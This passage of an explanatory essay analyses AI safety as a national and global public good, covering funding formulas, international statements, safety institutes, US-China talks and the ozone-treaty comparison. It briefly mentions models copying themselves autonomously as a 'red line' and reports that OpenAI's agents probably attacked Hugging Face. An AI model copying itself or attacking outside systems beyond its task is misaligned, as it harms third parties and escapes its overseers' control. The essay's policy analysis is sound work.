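The formula rewards broad support because free riding is worse when more companies share the benefit. By Samuelson's rule, a dollar spent on the project is just worth spending if each of the ten companies gains 10 cents from it. But no company would give a dollar to get back 10 cents. Under quadratic funding, one more dollar from any of the ten raises the project's total by about $10, so the company gets its dollar back. In theory, the companies then fund the right amount of research for the group.

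However, that group doesn't include the public. If only developers contribute, the formula counts only what the research is worth to them, and they may favour work that improves their products. Trout's fee is meant to correct this by charging developers for the danger they pose to the public, so the matching scheme depends on setting the fee at roughly the right level.

The formula also makes collusion very profitable. A company with $10 million to give could pass it through ten subsidiaries and raise the government's contribution from nothing to $90 million. Separate companies can do something similar. Suppose each of ten companies has a pet project that is useless to the others. If each gives $1 million to its own project, the government adds nothing. If each instead gives $100,000 to every project, each project gets $10 million, and the government pays $90 million toward projects that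 each benefit only one company.

The government could treat companies with the same owner as one contributor and fine those that trade favours, as Trout recommends. But ten developers that back the same ten projects may be colluding or may just agree on what is worth studying. With so few companies, a fixed match of one public dollar for each private dollar would be safer. It wouldn't reward broad support, but the government would pay the same $10 million however the companies divided their contributions.

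## How much of it has to be organised between countries?

A government can tax, insure or audit only the companies within its reach, but a model trained in one country can harm people in any other. Several groups have therefore called AI safety a *global* public good, meaning one whose benefits cross borders, though they disagree about what the good is. Much of the work doesn't need a treaty, but a country can't keep other countries' strongest models safe on its own.

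### Four statements from 2024

Blomquist and colleagues compare four documents that appeared between July and September 2024.

| Who wrote it | What they treat as the public good | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice | Technical safeguards and ways to check them | Emergency plans, an international body and research funds |
| Chinese government and academic institutions | The ability to govern AI | Cooperation between governments, companies and others |
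| The UN's advisory body on AI | Knowledge, institutions and the means to develop AI | A scientific panel, a training network and a global fund |
| 21 researchers and policy specialists, in the Manhattan Declaration | Scientific understanding of AI | Research that includes all regions |

Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints the recommendations of the Venice group, which included Chinese and Western scientists, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Developers would have to show their own governments that a model won't cross "red lines", such as copying itself autonomously or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Less capable models would need only limited tests. An international body would make sure that governments took basic precautions, such as keeping a register of models, and countries could shut out products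 that didn't meet the common standards. The scientists also want research funds that eventually equal a third of world spending on AI research and development.

Even under this plan, national authorities would do most of the checking. The international body would mainly check on the authorities.

The Manhattan Declaration's signatories also want to promote AI itself as a global public good. AI doesn't fit the economic definition of a public good, because a company can turn customers away and a government can block exports. None of the four documents commits a government to anything.

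### Which parts need other countries?

| Work | Can one country do it alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a safety method | Yes | Other countries can copy a published method |
| Protecting its own hospitals and power grid | Mostly | The defences work wherever the attacker is |
| Setting conditions for imported models | Partly | Foreign companies want its customers, but people can still download free models |
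| Learning about attacks that began abroad | No | Somebody abroad has to report them |
| Keeping safeguards on the strongest models | No | Criminals can use whichever developer is least careful |

The first row is the best-shot case, because a breakthrough in Toronto or Beijing can help everybody. The last row is close to the weakest-link case, because a careful developer in London can't make up for a careless one elsewhere.

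Not every country has to take part, however. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. An agreement about the most dangerous models could start with the United States and China and still cover most of the developers that matter. It would have to include more countries as cheaper models became more capable, and it would do little about models that people had already downloaded.

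Blomquist and colleagues suggest building up from national rules. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear safety improved at home before it influenced international standards, and aviation and food safety developed in a similar way. They also point out that it would waste time to negotiate a treaty about something a single company could fix. This approach is harder with AI because nuclear regulators had decades to learn from one another, while a new model can reach every country on the day of its release.

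### Could one country pay for everybody?

In Mancur Olson's "privileged" group, described earlier, one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it. A country can be in that position simply because it is large. Suppose a $1 billion research programme would cut the chance of everyone on Earth dying by one in a million. As before, an American would pay $10 for this. Suppose that people in Britain and New Zealand would each pay the same, and that people in China, where incomes are lower, would each pay $2.50.

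| Country | What the programme is worth to its own people | Worth paying for alone? |
|---|---|---|
| China | $3.5 billion | Yes |
| United States | $3.4 billion | Yes |
| Britain | $0.7 billion | No |
| New Zealand | $0.05 billion | No |

Either large country would gain enough from this programme to pay for it alone, but each would rather the other paid. If the United States pays, it gains a net $2.4 billion, while China gains $3.5 billion without paying. Each might therefore wait for the other. If the programme cost $5 billion, neither would pay for it alone, although it would be worth $6.9 billion to the two together.

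Olson expected the largest members of a group to pay more than their share while the small ones benefited without paying. In government testing of AI, the larger country has so far spent less. The American testing centre's budget is $15 million a year, about a sixth of the British institute's, according to Delo. Including private spending changes the comparison, since the American company Anthropic alone probably spends several times the British budget on computing power for safety research. But companies choose that work themselves, and the American government could easily afford more.

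Money is much less useful for getting other countries to be careful. The United States can make its own developers wait, but if they wait longer than their lead over Chinese companies, a Chinese company will have the strongest model. With a six-month lead, American developers could spend up to six months on extra testing without falling behind. For any longer delay, the United States would have to get China's cooperation or accept second place.

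The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, instead calls the same lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead helps defenders find flaws first, but it doesn't protect against faults in the leader's own models. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that acting alone can make rivals race harder.

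China can also provide some safety by itself, because its companies make many of the best downloadable models. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. Delo adds that officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. China would presumably do this to protect itself, but a hospital in Brazil would be safer too, though Brazil would lose some good free models.

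### Institutes and scientific panels

The network of national AI institutes grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leaders of ten countries and the European Union promised to coordinate their work on the science of AI safety (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). Institutes and offices from ten members founded the network in San Francisco that November: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and added measurement and evaluation.

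The network's most useful product so far is probably joint testing. In the first exercise, institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and learned that small differences in method could change the results. This matters because a government can't rely on another country's tests unless both countries measure the same thing. But the network can't require a developer or a member to do anything, and China doesn't belong to it. Delo notes that several Chinese agencies share oversight of AI and none specialises in its safety, so it's also unclear which of them the network would invite.

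Scientific assessment is easier to share than testing, because a review of the evidence takes the same work to write however many countries read it. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The report summarises what researchers know about AI's abilities and risks but doesn't recommend policies.

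The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, as the UN's advisory body had proposed. Its 40 members are to summarise the evidence each year, but their remit excludes military uses of AI. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against. The panel's work overlaps with Bengio's report, but countries that had no part in the Bletchley summit may trust the panel more because they had a vote on its members.

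Both groups can give governments a common set of facts, but they cannot inspect a model that a company refuses to show them. Their findings about the newest models therefore depend largely on what developers and national institutes choose to publish.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI safety and held the first round in September. China's commerce ministry said the round was part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the round. This puts AI before senior officials who meet anyway, but a dispute over tariffs could also end the AI talks.

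On 25 and 26 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The summit didn't produce a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

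Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Neither government appears to have published results from that round by early December.

Presidents Trump and Xi reached one understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this isn't in any written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation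 would also meet the condition as Bessent described it.

A more basic problem is that the governments may have no information to send through the incident channel. Delo points out that neither federal law nor the White House accord requires American developers to report dangerous incidents to the government. In China, many of the people with the most technical knowledge work at private institutes that can't demand a company's records. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have spent that week suspecting the American government, and Washington couldn't have corrected the mistake.

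Both governments using the channel depend on companies to tell them about AI incidents. The Cold War hotline, which people often compare to the channel, connected governments that could detect a missile launch with their own radar and satellites. A domestic reporting law would therefore improve the channel more than better equipment would, and each country can pass one without the other's consent.

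Support for that kind of cooperation seems wider than support for slowing down. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, leading Chinese experts rejected recent calls for restraint from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Turkish site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development came first. But Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". That position also leaves more room for exchanging warnings than for common limits.

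### Objections to the global label

Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety everybody's problem could let the few companies and states that create most of the danger avoid responsibility. Logically, people can share a benefit without sharing its cost equally. Clean air is a public good, but the owner of a smoky factory still has to pay for the filter. The worry is politically justified, though, because several AI companies already say they would pause if all their rivals did, and calling safety a global problem gives them a respectable reason to wait. Starting with national duties, as Blomquist and colleagues recommend, reduces this risk because a regulator can hold a particular company responsible.

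Poorer countries complain instead that they had little part in creating the risk, and that expensive safety rules could keep them from building or using AI. They raised the same objection to limits on greenhouse gases, which rich countries had emitted for a century while industrialising. Xi has appealed to this feeling, warning that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

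Blomquist and colleagues don't think a poor country's government can give up a say in the rules now in return for a promise that safe AI will eventually make every country richer. They are right, since nobody has agreed to share the gains. The Venice scientists' thresholds are a better answer than that promise. Under them, a start-up in Nairobi that adapts a small model to give farming advice would face only limited testing, while the full burden would fall on a few rich developers.

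But thresholds don't help when developers restrict a model to approved users. A Kenyan hospital may then face attacks made with a free model while it waits for permission to use the best defensive one. Supplying such hospitals with tools and trained staff would cost rich countries some money, but it would give poor countries a reason to support the restrictions.

The third objection is that rivals won't share work that strengthens the other side. Much safety research also improves a model's abilities, so an American official may think that publishing a method helps China. One reply from former American officials, reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), is that safety talks would show the United States how far China had progressed and where it was vulnerable. This is a good reason for the United States to attend, but if Chinese officials also believe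 the talks would reveal this, they will say less.

Countries could still share the safety methods that reveal little about how to build a better model, as Blomquist and colleagues suggest. American officials set a precedent in the 1960s when they talked publicly about the coded locks on their nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit similar ones. Such a lock makes an enemy's missile less likely to go off without permission, without making it more powerful. For other research, a capable country outside the rivalry could act as a trusted intermediary, though the countries with the most advanced AI are the rivals themselves.

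### Why ozone went better than climate

In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and production has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. Climate agreements have had nearly as many members but much less effect. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990.

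The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of what the United States stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol and from the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone, acting alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone, with other countries | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Climate, acting alone | About zero | $325 billion |
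| Climate, with other countries | $12 billion | $325 billion |

For ozone, the United States was a privileged member of the group. It would have gained about 65 times its costs even if nobody else had acted, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. For climate, it expected to lose either way, and it never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. (The climate estimates date from around 2000. Clean energy has since become far cheaper, and many economists now expect more damage from warming.)

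The ozone treaty cost little because a few chemical companies made most of the gases and could sell substitutes. Fossil fuels powered nearly the whole economy and had no comparable substitute at the time. The ozone treaty also helped poorer countries comply by giving them about ten extra years and a fund that covered their additional costs. Members agreed to restrict trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, so staying out wasn't worthwhile. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, by contrast, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Blomquist and colleagues cite an account of the Paris negotiations in which powerful states pushed to weaken the binding parts.

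AI, like ozone-depleting chemicals, has few producers. An agreement on AI could also require as little of countries as the ozone agreement did, depending on what it covers. A country gives up little by isolating agents properly during tests or reporting incidents, and a large country gains from doing so even if its rival doesn't. Slowing development is more like cutting greenhouse gas emissions, because a country gives up profits and perhaps military strength while others share the benefit.

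Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect than cheating on the ozone treaty. In 2018, scientists noticed that one banned gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. They traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped. Air samples can't show whether a company has trained a dangerous model. The Venice scientists therefore want research on ways to check this without exposing commercial secrets, for example with audits or devices built into AI chips.

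Limits on chip sales might also work like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, since few companies can make the best chips. The United States already limits sales to China, and in November it stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. But a country could escape the ozone restrictions by complying with the treaty. The chip restrictions give Chinese developers no reason to adopt stricter safeguards, because doing so wouldn't get them better American chips.
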